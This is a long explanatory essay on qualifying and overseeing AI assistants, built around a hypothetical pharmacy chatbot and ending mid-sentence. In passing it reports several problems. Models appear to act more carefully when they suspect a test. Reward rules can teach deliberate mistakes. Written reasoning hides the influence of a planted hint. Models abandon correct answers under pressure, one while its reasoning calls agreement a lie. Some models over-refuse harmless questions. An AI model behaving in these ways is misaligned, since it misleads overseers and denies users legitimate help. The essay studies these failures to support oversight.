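A witness who was competent in March will almost certainly still be competent in June, but a language model may not be, because the company that runs it can replace it under the same name. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. In the first version of their paper, its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version had tended to call numbers prime and the June version to call them composite, so the model had probably never been good at the task, and a test with both kinds of number would have shown this. An update could also reverse the habits of the pharmacy's AI assistant without warning, and if every dose in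 its test is safe, the assistant could pass by always saying "yes, that's fine".

The company can ask its supplier to keep one version available for a fixed period and can rerun its tests before switching. It should also retest when it changes its own instructions or database, since these affect the answers too.

Models may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Evaluators have sometimes found remarks about possibly being tested in the reasoning that some models write before answering. If a model is more careful in tests than in ordinary use, its test results overstate how well it ordinarily performs.

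A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of its conduct than for tests of its knowledge. Scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave tend to be elaborate and a little implausible, while a question about cough syrup looks the same whether a tester or a customer sends it. An overseer can reduce the risk further by mixing test questions with the assistant's normal traffic, as PCAST wanted laboratories to do with forensic samples. For a pharmacy's assistant, this would cost little and do no harm, since nobody would take the medicine.

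### Rules that resemble qualification

Some laws already tie an AI system to a stated use. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, depends heavily on a system's **intended purpose**, which is the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. For systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, the provider must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for the particular groups of people it is meant for. A company that uses a system for a high-risk purpose it wasn't sold for takes over the provider's duties, which is close to a rule against function creep.

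These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 for most high-risk uses and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on those dates in May 2026.

Medical-device law has applied a similar idea for longer, and its authorisations can be very specific. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system that it allowed to make a screening decision without a doctor interpreting the image. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina. Its authorisation was narrower than a firearms examiner's registration in the Netherlands, covering only photographs from one model of camera, and only adults aged 22 or over who had diabetes and no previous diagnosis of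 retinopathy. In a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the system detected about 87% of the patients who needed attention and correctly cleared about 90% of those who did not. It gives no result if the photograph is too poor.

The FDA also has a way to handle new versions. A manufacturer can submit a plan that lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The pharmacy could likewise decide now which tests a new model must pass.

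Both systems share a weakness in that they largely let the seller choose the product's purpose. A court decides for itself what an expert's field is, but a company that says its chatbot is for general information and not for medical use may avoid the strictest rules, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. The rules take into account advertising as well as the small print, so a company can't advertise its product as a doctor and then deny it in the small print. They work less well when a use is widely known but not advertised.

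Eric Bressman and colleagues, writing in a medical journal in 2025, asked whether it was time to license clinical AI much as states license doctors. The attraction is that a licence can cover a broad range of work, as a doctor's does, and a board can restrict or withdraw it. But an exam works for doctors partly because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who can answer hard questions about heart failure can almost certainly also read a weight off a chart. That inference is much less safe with a language model, as the 24 out of 40 on infants illustrates, so a licensing exam for AI would have to test many things that exams for medical students leave out.

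Supervised practice carries over better to AI systems. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system handled that class alone. If they found no mistakes in 250, the error rate for the class would probably be under 1.2%. That may be acceptable for repeating a prescription that a doctor has already written, particularly as the reviewed cases are real patients and not exam questions. The same result would be weak evidence that the system could decide what to prescribe in the first place. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would have let AI systems make that decision if the state authorised them and the FDA had approved or cleared them.

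California has regulated the credentials that AI systems claim instead of their competence. Its law AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends the ban on posing as a licensed health professional to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. Neither an AI system nor its advertising may use terms, letters or phrases that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice, and the professional licensing boards can enforce this. False titles are a real danger, but banning them would not have stopped Roy Meadow, whose title was genuine. A chatbot that tells a mother it is not a pharmacist complies with AB 489 even if it then gives her the wrong dose for her baby.

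## Can an AI system be made to decline questions outside its competence?

The mother asking about her baby's dose would be better off with "I can't answer that, please ask a pharmacist" than with a wrong number. In court, English and German rules require experts to say when a question is outside their competence, and Goudge's Recommendation 129 asks judges to restrain experts who go beyond it. Similarly, a developer can train an AI model to decline such questions, and the organisation that deploys it can put a separate check between the model and the user.

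### Why guessing pays

Language models guess for much the same reason students do in exams. Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a small chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining, and the tenth might score declining below an answer containing errors. Developers want good results on these tests, so they end up rewarding guesses. When the researchers asked one leading model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

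The remedy is to charge for mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *k* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *k*

Answering beats declining when this is above zero, which means when

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

If a test does not penalize wrong answers, guessing can only raise a model's expected score. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and declining to answer earns 0. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident, and if it loses 9 points, only above 90%. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the required confidence in their instructions, so that a single model can be more or less cautious depending on the task.

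Suppose customers send the pharmacy's assistant ten questions. Six are about adult doses, which it gets right 98% of the time, and four are about infant doses, which it gets right 60% of the time.

| | Average score if mistakes cost nothing | Average score if mistakes cost 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers all ten | 8.28 | −7.2 |
| Answers only the six about adults | 5.88 | 4.8 |

A developer whose scoring doesn't penalize wrong answers will prefer the assistant that guesses about infants. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, an assistant that is right about infants 60% of the time loses 3 points per answer on average (0.6 − 0.4 × 9), so declining scores much better.

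But this rule works only if the assistant's confidence matches its accuracy, which is called calibration. Suppose its confidence about infants is 95%, perhaps because the questions look like the ones about adults. At that confidence, the expected gain is half a point per question (0.95 − 0.05 × 9), so the assistant answers all ten and scores −7.2, even though it followed the rule. The duty to speak up fails in the same way when experts don't notice that a question is outside their field.

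Very high penalties also make an assistant's reliability hard to check. If recommending a dangerous dose is 999 times as bad as a right answer is good, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 99.9% confident. Checking that these answers are that reliable would take about 3,000 of them without a mistake.

### Training the model to decline

Developers can use the same scoring in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it produce many answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely. A 2025 method called TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a mistake, so answering scores better on average than declining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A pharmacy would want a higher threshold than a quiz app, and ideally the same model could serve both.

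An early attempt to train a model to follow the user's stated confidence threshold failed, and the model declined about as often at every setting. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced much of the problem to a routine step in the training arithmetic. The training program collects several answers to the same question, subtracts their average score from each, and divides by how spread out the scores are. Suppose half the answers are right and each right answer earns 1 point. If a mistake costs 1 point, the scores are 1 and −1, with an average of 0 and a spread of 1, so the adjustment leaves them at 1 and −1. If a mistake costs 9 points, the scores are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a spread of 5. The adjusted scores are again 1 and −1, so the harsher penalty doesn't change what the model learns.

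He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the scores at the highest bars so that those questions didn't dominate the training. When they raised the bar from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their smaller model declined rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the bar, though its accuracy still fell short of 90%.

Other developers train models to state a confidence with each answer, but a poorly designed scoring rule can reward deliberate mistakes. Suppose the penalty is the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model with an even chance of being right does best on average by stating 50%, which brings a penalty of 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong. If it instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states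 0%, it receives no penalty and is perfectly calibrated, even though the answer is useless.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models trained under badly designed rules can learn to make deliberate mistakes on some questions. Adding one point for a right answer fixes the example, because an honest attempt then earns 0.25 on average, while a deliberate mistake still earns 0.

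### What happens on unfamiliar subjects

He and colleagues trained their models on mathematics and on general-knowledge questions that require combining several facts, then tested them more widely. They set the bar for accuracy at ten levels from 0% to 90% and measured how far the models fell below it on average. The larger model's average shortfall was under 1 percentage point on the kinds of question it had trained on and on a broad set of academic questions. It was 7 points on graduate-level science and 37 on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions.

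That last result is worse than it may look. When the model had to answer everything, it got only 8% of those questions right. If its accuracy had stayed at 8% whatever the bar, the average shortfall would have been about 38 points. So although the training made the model decline more of these questions, it barely helped it choose *which* ones to decline. He and colleagues think that mistakes on such questions more often come from missing facts, which leaves less for a confidence target to work with. An assistant that has the old recipe for a cold remedy is missing a fact in this way, and nothing about the question need make its answer less confident. (Both models were small by current standards, so these figures may be too pessimistic about the best commercial systems.)

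Other research from 2026 is divided on how well calibration carries over:

- *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics and improved their calibration on science and trivia questions too, though it treats SimpleQA as a more extreme change of subject.
- *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that its advantage carried over between mathematics and computer code.
- *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that confidence learned on mathematics transferred to factual questions.
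- *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) found that one method's advantage, learned on trivia, did not hold on biomedical questions.
- *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable benefit when moving between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

The move from trivia to biomedicine most resembles a pharmacy buying a general-purpose model and relying on the developer's calibration.

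Training that shapes a model's conduct has a similar problem. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training often carries over poorly. Attempts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved AI, instead of badly behaved AI, made no substantial difference in realistic tests. Neither source is about declining questions, so this evidence is indirect. But saying "I don't know" is partly a habit of conduct, so an overseer who has seen a model do it properly when asked about adult doses still has to test whether it does so for infant doses.

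### A check outside the model

A judge can interrupt an expert who has strayed outside their field without noticing. The simplest equivalent for an AI system is a scope classifier, a program, often a smaller model, that labels each question "permitted" or "not permitted" before the assistant answers. The pharmacy could train one on example questions that its qualification file covers and others that the file excludes. Telling the assistant its scope in its instructions is less dependable. *OffTopicEval* found that models with such instructions often answered off-topic questions that had been reworded to look relevant.

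The classifier has to read the whole conversation, because a question like "Is the other one ok for her?" looks harmless unless an earlier message mentioned a four-month-old. A second classifier should read the answer, because an answer can go outside the area of competence even when the question stays within it, as the engineer's did in the Florida car accident case. For example, a customer might ask about ibuprofen for an adult, and the assistant might add that children can take half.

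A classifier makes two kinds of mistake, and how many of each depends on how common bad questions are. Suppose the assistant receives 100,000 questions a month, of which 2,000 are out of scope. The classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly stops 3% of the others:

- Out of scope and stopped: 1,900
- Out of scope and missed: 100
- In scope and wrongly stopped: 2,940

So about 61% of the customers it stops had asked a permitted question, even though the classifier is right about 97% of the time.

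Real systems can decline questions more reliably on some subjects. In January 2025 Anthropic described a pair of classifiers that checked Claude's incoming questions and outgoing answers for help with weapons of mass destruction. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added about 24% to the cost of running the model. An earlier version had refused far too many harmless questions.

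But dangerous weapons are a fairly well-defined topic. A scope classifier recognises topics, so it would correctly pass the question about the cold remedy whose recipe had changed. Catching a mistake in the answer requires checking whether the answer is likely to be right.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, built such a check. They marked 8,000 of a model's answers to trivia questions as right or wrong, then trained a separate "selector" to predict whether a new answer was right. The system showed an answer only if the estimated chance was above a bar, set at 65% or 85%. For comparison, they tried a simpler filter that asked the original model whether its own answer was true and then corrected its confidence using questions with known answers. Their figures work out as follows for every 100 trivia questions, averaged over the two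 bars:

| | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filter | 15.6 | 4.6 | At least 30 |
| Trained selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | At least 19 |

The selector showed far more right answers without showing more wrong ones, so it was better at distinguishing the two. It still withheld at least two in five of the right answers. The researchers also tried four ways of training the model itself to decline, but on average none scored as well as even the simple filter. That training was brief, so the results don't rule out the approach, but it took twelve times as many computing hours as the selector. The selector also leaves the original model unchanged, so it may suit a company that can't retrain its supplier's model.

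The researchers then used the selector, unchanged, on questions that people had typed into Google. At the 85% bar, only 66% of the answers it showed were right, compared with 89% on trivia. By the researchers' scoring, declining every question would have been slightly better. Automatic marking had rejected some valid answers, and correcting a sample of them brought the score close to zero, still no better than never answering. Both sets contain short factual questions in English. A company that calibrates a check on questions its staff wrote could have the same problem with questions from real customers.

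### Passing the question to a person

A check can pass uncertain questions to a pharmacist instead of refusing them, which turns most of its false alarms into delays. In the invented example above, the classifier stops 4,840 questions a month. Reviewing them at four minutes each would take about 320 hours, which is full-time work for two pharmacists. If the company has only one, it can let more questions through or make people wait. It may also be tempted to rush the pharmacist, which would make the review a formality.

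The system also has to identify cases where a person would do better. In 2023 Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues published a method called CoDoC, which uses past cases to find the confidence levels at which a medical AI tends to outperform doctors, and refers other cases to a doctor. They applied it to past breast-screening results from Britain, where two doctors normally read each scan. It would have reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the doctors' workload by about two thirds. This was a simulation on old records, and doctors may behave differently when they know the AI's confidence was low. The method also required records of whether the AI or the doctor was right, which hospitals collect for cancer screening but a pharmacy chat service probably doesn't.

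### A guarantee with a condition

Conformal methods can turn a confidence score into a guarantee about how often a system will give wrong answers. They need a set of past questions with known answers, but not a well-calibrated model. The pharmacy could proceed like this:

1. Collect 999 recent customer questions, run the assistant on each, and have pharmacists mark the answers.
2. Sort the answers from the most to the least confident.
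3. Go down the list and stop before the tenth wrong answer. The assistant will in future answer only above that level of confidence.

The chance that the next customer receives a wrong answer is then at most (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%. The 1 added to the 9 allows for the possibility that the new answer is wrong. If the confidence score is useless, the tenth mistake comes early and the assistant answers hardly any questions, but the 1% limit still holds.

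As Terven and colleagues note, a guarantee like that 1% error limit covers all questions, including those the system declines. If the assistant answered only 100 of the 999 questions and got nine wrong, the error rate among customers who received an answer would be 9%. The guarantee is also an average over all customers, so most of the mistakes could be about infants. The pharmacy can set a separate threshold for infants, but only if it has enough marked questions about them.

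The method also assumes that the new question is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that all 1,000 were equally likely to arrive in any order. A flu outbreak, a new product or an update to the model can break this assumption, and the calculation will not show it.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested thresholds on a different subject from the one they were set on. For two of the models, a threshold set on one collection of academic questions was so strict that it let through no answers to a collection of school science questions. Terven's selector, by contrast, had let through too many wrong answers. The researchers concluded that the method needs marked examples from the new subject. A conformal guarantee therefore can't qualify a system to answer questions in a subject where it hasn't been tested.

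### The cost of declining

The scoring rule doesn't penalise declining, which roughly suits court, where the lawyers can call a statistician if a paediatrician declines a question about probability. But a customer who gets no answer from an AI system may have nobody else to ask, or may try a less careful chatbot.

A bare refusal to answer a question about an overdose can be dangerous, even though overdoses are an obvious subject to exclude. Someone who has taken too much paracetamol can feel well for a day while it damages their liver, and the antidote works best within about eight hours. An assistant that replies "I can only discuss normal doses" stays within its scope but may delay the customer's treatment. It should decline to judge the dose and tell the customer to get emergency help immediately.

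The cost can go into the formula. If declining costs *h* points, answering pays when

*p* > (*k* − *h*)/(1 + *k*)

With a penalty of 9 for mistakes, the bar is 90% if there is no penalty for declining and 80% if that penalty is 1. The right bar therefore depends on what happens after the refusal. If a pharmacist can take over within a minute, the penalty for declining, *h*, is close to zero and the assistant can be strict. At night, the company could lower the bar, but it would usually do better to lower *h*, for instance by giving the number of a phone line that is open.

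Developers have sometimes made models far too cautious. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, which includes 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a computer program). A version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused more than a third of them. *CalibraRL* (2026) describes training meant to discourage both unnecessary refusals and wrong answers. An overseer can monitor both by having pharmacists mark a random sample of the answers that the checks blocked. Companies are less likely to check blocked answers, because customers rarely complain about good advice that was withheld.

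### Making the provider pay

Experts who ignore their duties risk losing a fee, a lawsuit or a licence. None of this can happen to a language model, so any penalty has to fall on the company behind it. On 14 October 2026 eight US states, including Arizona and West Virginia, sued OpenAI in their own courts. They accuse ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice (Marc Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). They also allege that OpenAI designed it to win users' trust, and that it then encouraged delusions and helped people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

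OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. This mostly addresses the complaints about children, and age-based safeguards don't protect an adult who receives a wrong dose.

The states' suits against OpenAI rely on consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). These laws largely concern deception, so a central question is likely to be whether OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safer than it was. A company can respond to such a claim by improving its product or by promising less.

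In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records. The company had advertised a rate of severe errors below 1 in 100,000, which the state alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain any such figures in future. To support the advertised rate by testing alone, it would have needed about 300,000 summaries without a severe error.

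Organisations that deploy AI can be liable too. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$800 to a man whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

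Heavy damages, however, push a company towards refusing too many questions. A customer who takes a wrong dose may sue, but one who gets no advice and becomes ill at home will rarely think of blaming the chatbot. In terms of the formula, the company pays for *k* but not for *h*. Foster had a similar worry about doctors, who can avoid the risk by declining to testify at all.

Penalties could also discourage testing. If a company finds in testing that its assistant gets infants' doses wrong 40% of the time and lets it answer anyway, the test results are the best evidence against the company, and a competitor that never tested has no such record. The German rule on experts' fees avoids rewarding ignorance, because an expert can lose the fee for failing to check whether a question is within their field. A similar rule for AI would hold a company responsible for what a careful test would have revealed,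 whether or not it ran one.

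## Can overseers cross-examine an AI system?

Someone still has to decide whether to believe an answer that passes every check. When the answer comes from an expert witness, a lawyer can question the witness first. The committee that drafts the US federal evidence rules doubted that hearsay law would fit AI output because, as Furman wrote in its May 2026 report, "an AI process cannot be cross-examined".

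Overseers can't cross-examine a facial recognition program, which returns a match and can't discuss it. They can literally cross-examine a language model, since anyone can question one for as long as they like. They can also do things that no court could do with a witness. An overseer can put the same question to a model a hundred times in separate conversations, each starting from the same point, whereas an expert remembers earlier answers and tries to stay consistent with them. The overseer can also change one fact and leave everything else the same.

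The committee's remark is still right in some ways. A model can't be prosecuted for lying, as a witness under oath can, and its explanation of an answer is more generated text, which may have little to do with how the model produced the answer. The draft note to proposed Rule 707 suggests that the opposing side could instead show that a system's outputs contradict each other, much as federal rules already allow when jurors hear a statement from someone who isn't in court. The note still calls the lack of cross-examination a concern, and one draft of the rule would have required a human expert whom lawyers could question at trial.

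Overseers need to know whether questioning can expose a wrong answer to someone who doesn't know the right one. Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's AI assistant, "I'm on simvastatin and the doctor has given me clarithromycin for my chest. Can I take both?" Clarithromycin, an antibiotic, slows the breakdown of the cholesterol drug simvastatin. Simvastatin can then build up and cause severe muscle damage, so doctors normally tell patients to stop taking it until they finish the antibiotic. The company excludes questions about prescription medicines, but the classifier misses this one, and the assistant replies that the combination is safe. This mistake is invented, and the best current models would probably answer correctly. A manager with no medical training sees the conversation and has to decide whether to phone the customer.

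### Asking the same question again

She could start by asking the question again in several new conversations. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an answer with little behind it tends to vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
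2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Another language model can do the sorting.
3. Measure how widely the answers are spread across the groups. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, add up −*p* × log₂ *p* over all the groups.

The result, called the semantic entropy, is 0 if the system answers all ten times that the combination is safe, about 0.47 if it answers nine times that it is safe and once that it is dangerous, and 1 if the answers are evenly split.

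Farquhar and colleagues tried this on 30 combinations of models and question sets. On average, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 69% for a similar measure that ignored meaning and so counted differences in wording as uncertainty. In one example, a model sometimes named the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a slightly different one. The models date from 2023, but researchers still build on the method. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes later versions that estimate the same uncertainty with less computation from a model's internal activity, though a company that rents its model from a supplier usually can't access that activity.

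Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't expose a mistake it makes every time, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit, and *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) calls it intrinsic. Such mistakes may be common on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On graduate-level science questions with four options, the largest model chose the same option at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the option was wrong. A smaller version was less consistent, but when it did choose the same option at least 80% of the time, it was wrong less often (36%).

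These models are now old, and a few of the questions may have had faulty answer keys. In a small check on newer Claude models, Ding found error rates between 20% and 43% among the answers they repeated most consistently. So the manager has good reason to phone the customer if the assistant's ten replies disagree, but if all ten are "safe", she knows only that the answer probably isn't a random guess.

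### Contradictions and altered facts

Asking different questions about a claim can reveal more than repeating the same question. In *LM vs LM* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues adapted cross-examination from the courtroom. One model makes a claim, and another questions it over several rounds, looking for answers that don't fit the claim. They found that this substantially improved the detection of factual errors.

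The manager could do the same by hand. In a new conversation, she could ask, "Which antibiotics should people on simvastatin avoid?" If the list includes clarithromycin, the assistant has contradicted itself. She can tell without knowing any pharmacology that one of its answers is wrong, though not which one.

Cross-examination also fails to expose a consistent mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, but a model that accepts only the false claim is consistent, so the test can't distinguish it from a model that is right. When both models in a pair had accepted a false claim, contradictions exposed the mistake in 30% to 78% of cases, depending on the test, after a correction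 for the models' tendency to say yes. Training a system to be more consistent can make its mistakes harder to detect, because it removes the contradictions without necessarily removing the mistakes.

Overseers can also change a fact and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Jo and Wilson describe a version that tests a model's explanation by changing the factor it presented as decisive and comparing the new answer with what the explanation implies. Suppose the assistant explains that the two medicines are safe together because they treat different conditions. The manager can pick any medicine in the shop whose leaflet warns against combining it with a medicine for a different condition, and ask about that pair. If the assistant correctly answers that the pair is dangerous, "different conditions" can't be the whole reason for its answer about simvastatin. If it answers that the pair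 is safe, she can use the leaflet to prove it wrong.

She could also replace clarithromycin with a made-up name, like the invented terms in the overclaiming experiments. An assistant that says simvastatin is safe with "dorvamycin" will apparently call anything safe. It is encouraging if the assistant recognises that dorvamycin doesn't exist, but that is easier than knowing what clarithromycin does.

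### Does the stated reasoning explain the answer?

Lawyers ask experts to go through their reasoning because a bad step is easier to attack than a conclusion. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can examine it in the same way. This helps only if the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by planting a hint. They might add to a multiple-choice question that a professor thinks the answer is C, then look at the cases where the model switches to C and check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), one earlier study found that reasoning models acknowledged the hint less than 20% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would see an argument for C that seemed to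 be based on the subject matter.

An overseer can also tamper with the model's written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword it. If the model gives the same answer regardless, the answer probably didn't depend much on the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can go on writing long after the answer is settled, but also that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. An overseer should probably trust the written steps of a long dose calculation more than an explanation of why two medicines don't interact, because the model can recall that kind of fact without reasoning.

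Human experts also give reasons that aren't their real ones, sometimes without realising it. A bite-mark examiner who has heard which suspect the police prefer may sincerely cite only the marks as the reason for a conclusion. An overseer can run the model again without the hint, but no one can make the examiner forget what the police prefer.

Even unfaithful reasoning can contain claims that someone can check. If the assistant writes that "clarithromycin does not affect the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin", the manager can't tell from the reasoning alone that this is wrong, but she can show the sentence to a pharmacist, who will see the mistake immediately.

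### When the model gives way

Cross-examiners rely on leading questions because a hostile witness won't volunteer anything useful. Language models, by contrast, are prone to sycophancy. They tend to agree with the person asking, so a leading question may produce the answer it suggests even if that answer is false.

Even a mild challenge can change a model's answer. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, depending on the model. When the user insisted on something false, models changed between 15% and 34% of their answers.

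Persistent pressure works much better. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one AI system play a user who was mistaken, confident and impossible to persuade. It argued with other models for up to 25 turns about 100 questions that contained a false assumption, using a new argument each time. The table shows how often each commercial model had endorsed the false assumption or failed to correct it at the start.

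| | After 5 turns | After 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

The models got only 2% to 8% of the questions wrong at the start, so most of this was retreat from a correct position. In one conversation, DeepSeek's model correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal. On the twelfth turn it agreed with the user that the lights weigh cars, although its written reasoning had described agreeing as a lie. Where Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the surrenders they analysed. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports the same pattern in multiple-choice tests, where it was the most common way for strong reasoning models to fail under pressure. An overseer trying to break down an answer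 might argue for 25 turns, though few customers will.

Dorothy Menges, the hair examiner in the Whitley trial, also gave way when the judge kept pressing her, but everyone in the courtroom could see it happen. If the manager receives only the final answer from a long conversation, she can't tell whether someone argued the model into it.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that pushback containing no new information can prompt a model to correct a mistake if it has enough room to reason before answering. If the model can give only a short reply, the same pushback is more likely to make it abandon a correct answer. The manager should therefore ask the assistant to work through the question again without telling it what she suspects.

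If a user says "I thought antibiotics were dangerous with statins" and the assistant changes its answer to agree, she can't tell whether it agrees because she is right or because she said so. She can find out by starting two new conversations, saying in one that she has heard the combination is dangerous and in the other that she has heard it is fine. If the assistant agrees with her both times, its answer depends on what she tells it, and she should ignore it. If it says "dangerous" both times, that is better evidence, though it could still be consistently wrong.

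### Asking for a source

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that he could find it in the standard legal databases. His question was reasonable, but he should have checked the databases instead of relying on ChatGPT's answer. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

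An overseer can check a model's answer by asking for a supporting document and the exact passage, then opening the document without the model's help. Developers can make this easier by having the system search a set of approved documents and build its answer from what it finds. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends this for hospitals, partly because staff can trace the answer and the system can more safely refuse when it finds no evidence.

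The manager is most likely to settle the simvastatin question by asking the assistant which page of the medicine's leaflet says the combination is safe. Either the assistant can't name a page, or she looks it up and finds clarithromycin listed among the medicines that patients must not take with simvastatin, a warning she can understand without any training.

Checking the leaflet works less well if the combination is safe, because leaflets rarely list the medicines that cause no problem. A missing warning could mean that the combination is harmless, that nobody has studied it, or that the leaflet is out of date. A model can also cite a real document that doesn't support its claim, or leave out one that contradicts it. The manager can catch the first problem by reading the cited passage, but someone without subject knowledge is unlikely to notice the omission.

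### A second opinion from another model

Asking a different company's model for a second opinion, as a patient might ask a second doctor, helps more when the two models make different mistakes. Suppose two assistants each get 10% of yes-or-no questions about interactions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time and both are right 81% of the time, so about 1.2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. Now suppose that whenever one is wrong, there is a 60% chance that the other is wrong too. Both are then wrong 6% of the time and right 86% of the time, so about 6.5% of the answers they agree on are wrong, compared with 10% of the answers from one assistant alone.

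The figures are invented, but models do share many mistakes, probably because they learn from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models tested gave the right answer, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model (90.5%).

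Adding more models therefore helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers and model families judge how pairs of sentences related to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Even a thousand models with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if they had been independent.

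Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in one test got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong. That is about 5% of the problems, more than twice the share expected from the correlations between pairs of models. A vote among the models could not have produced the right answer to any of these problems, because no model gave it.

Choosing a model from a different developer helps less than one might hope. If two models each accept a share *p* of false claims, and their errors have correlation *r*, the share that both accept is

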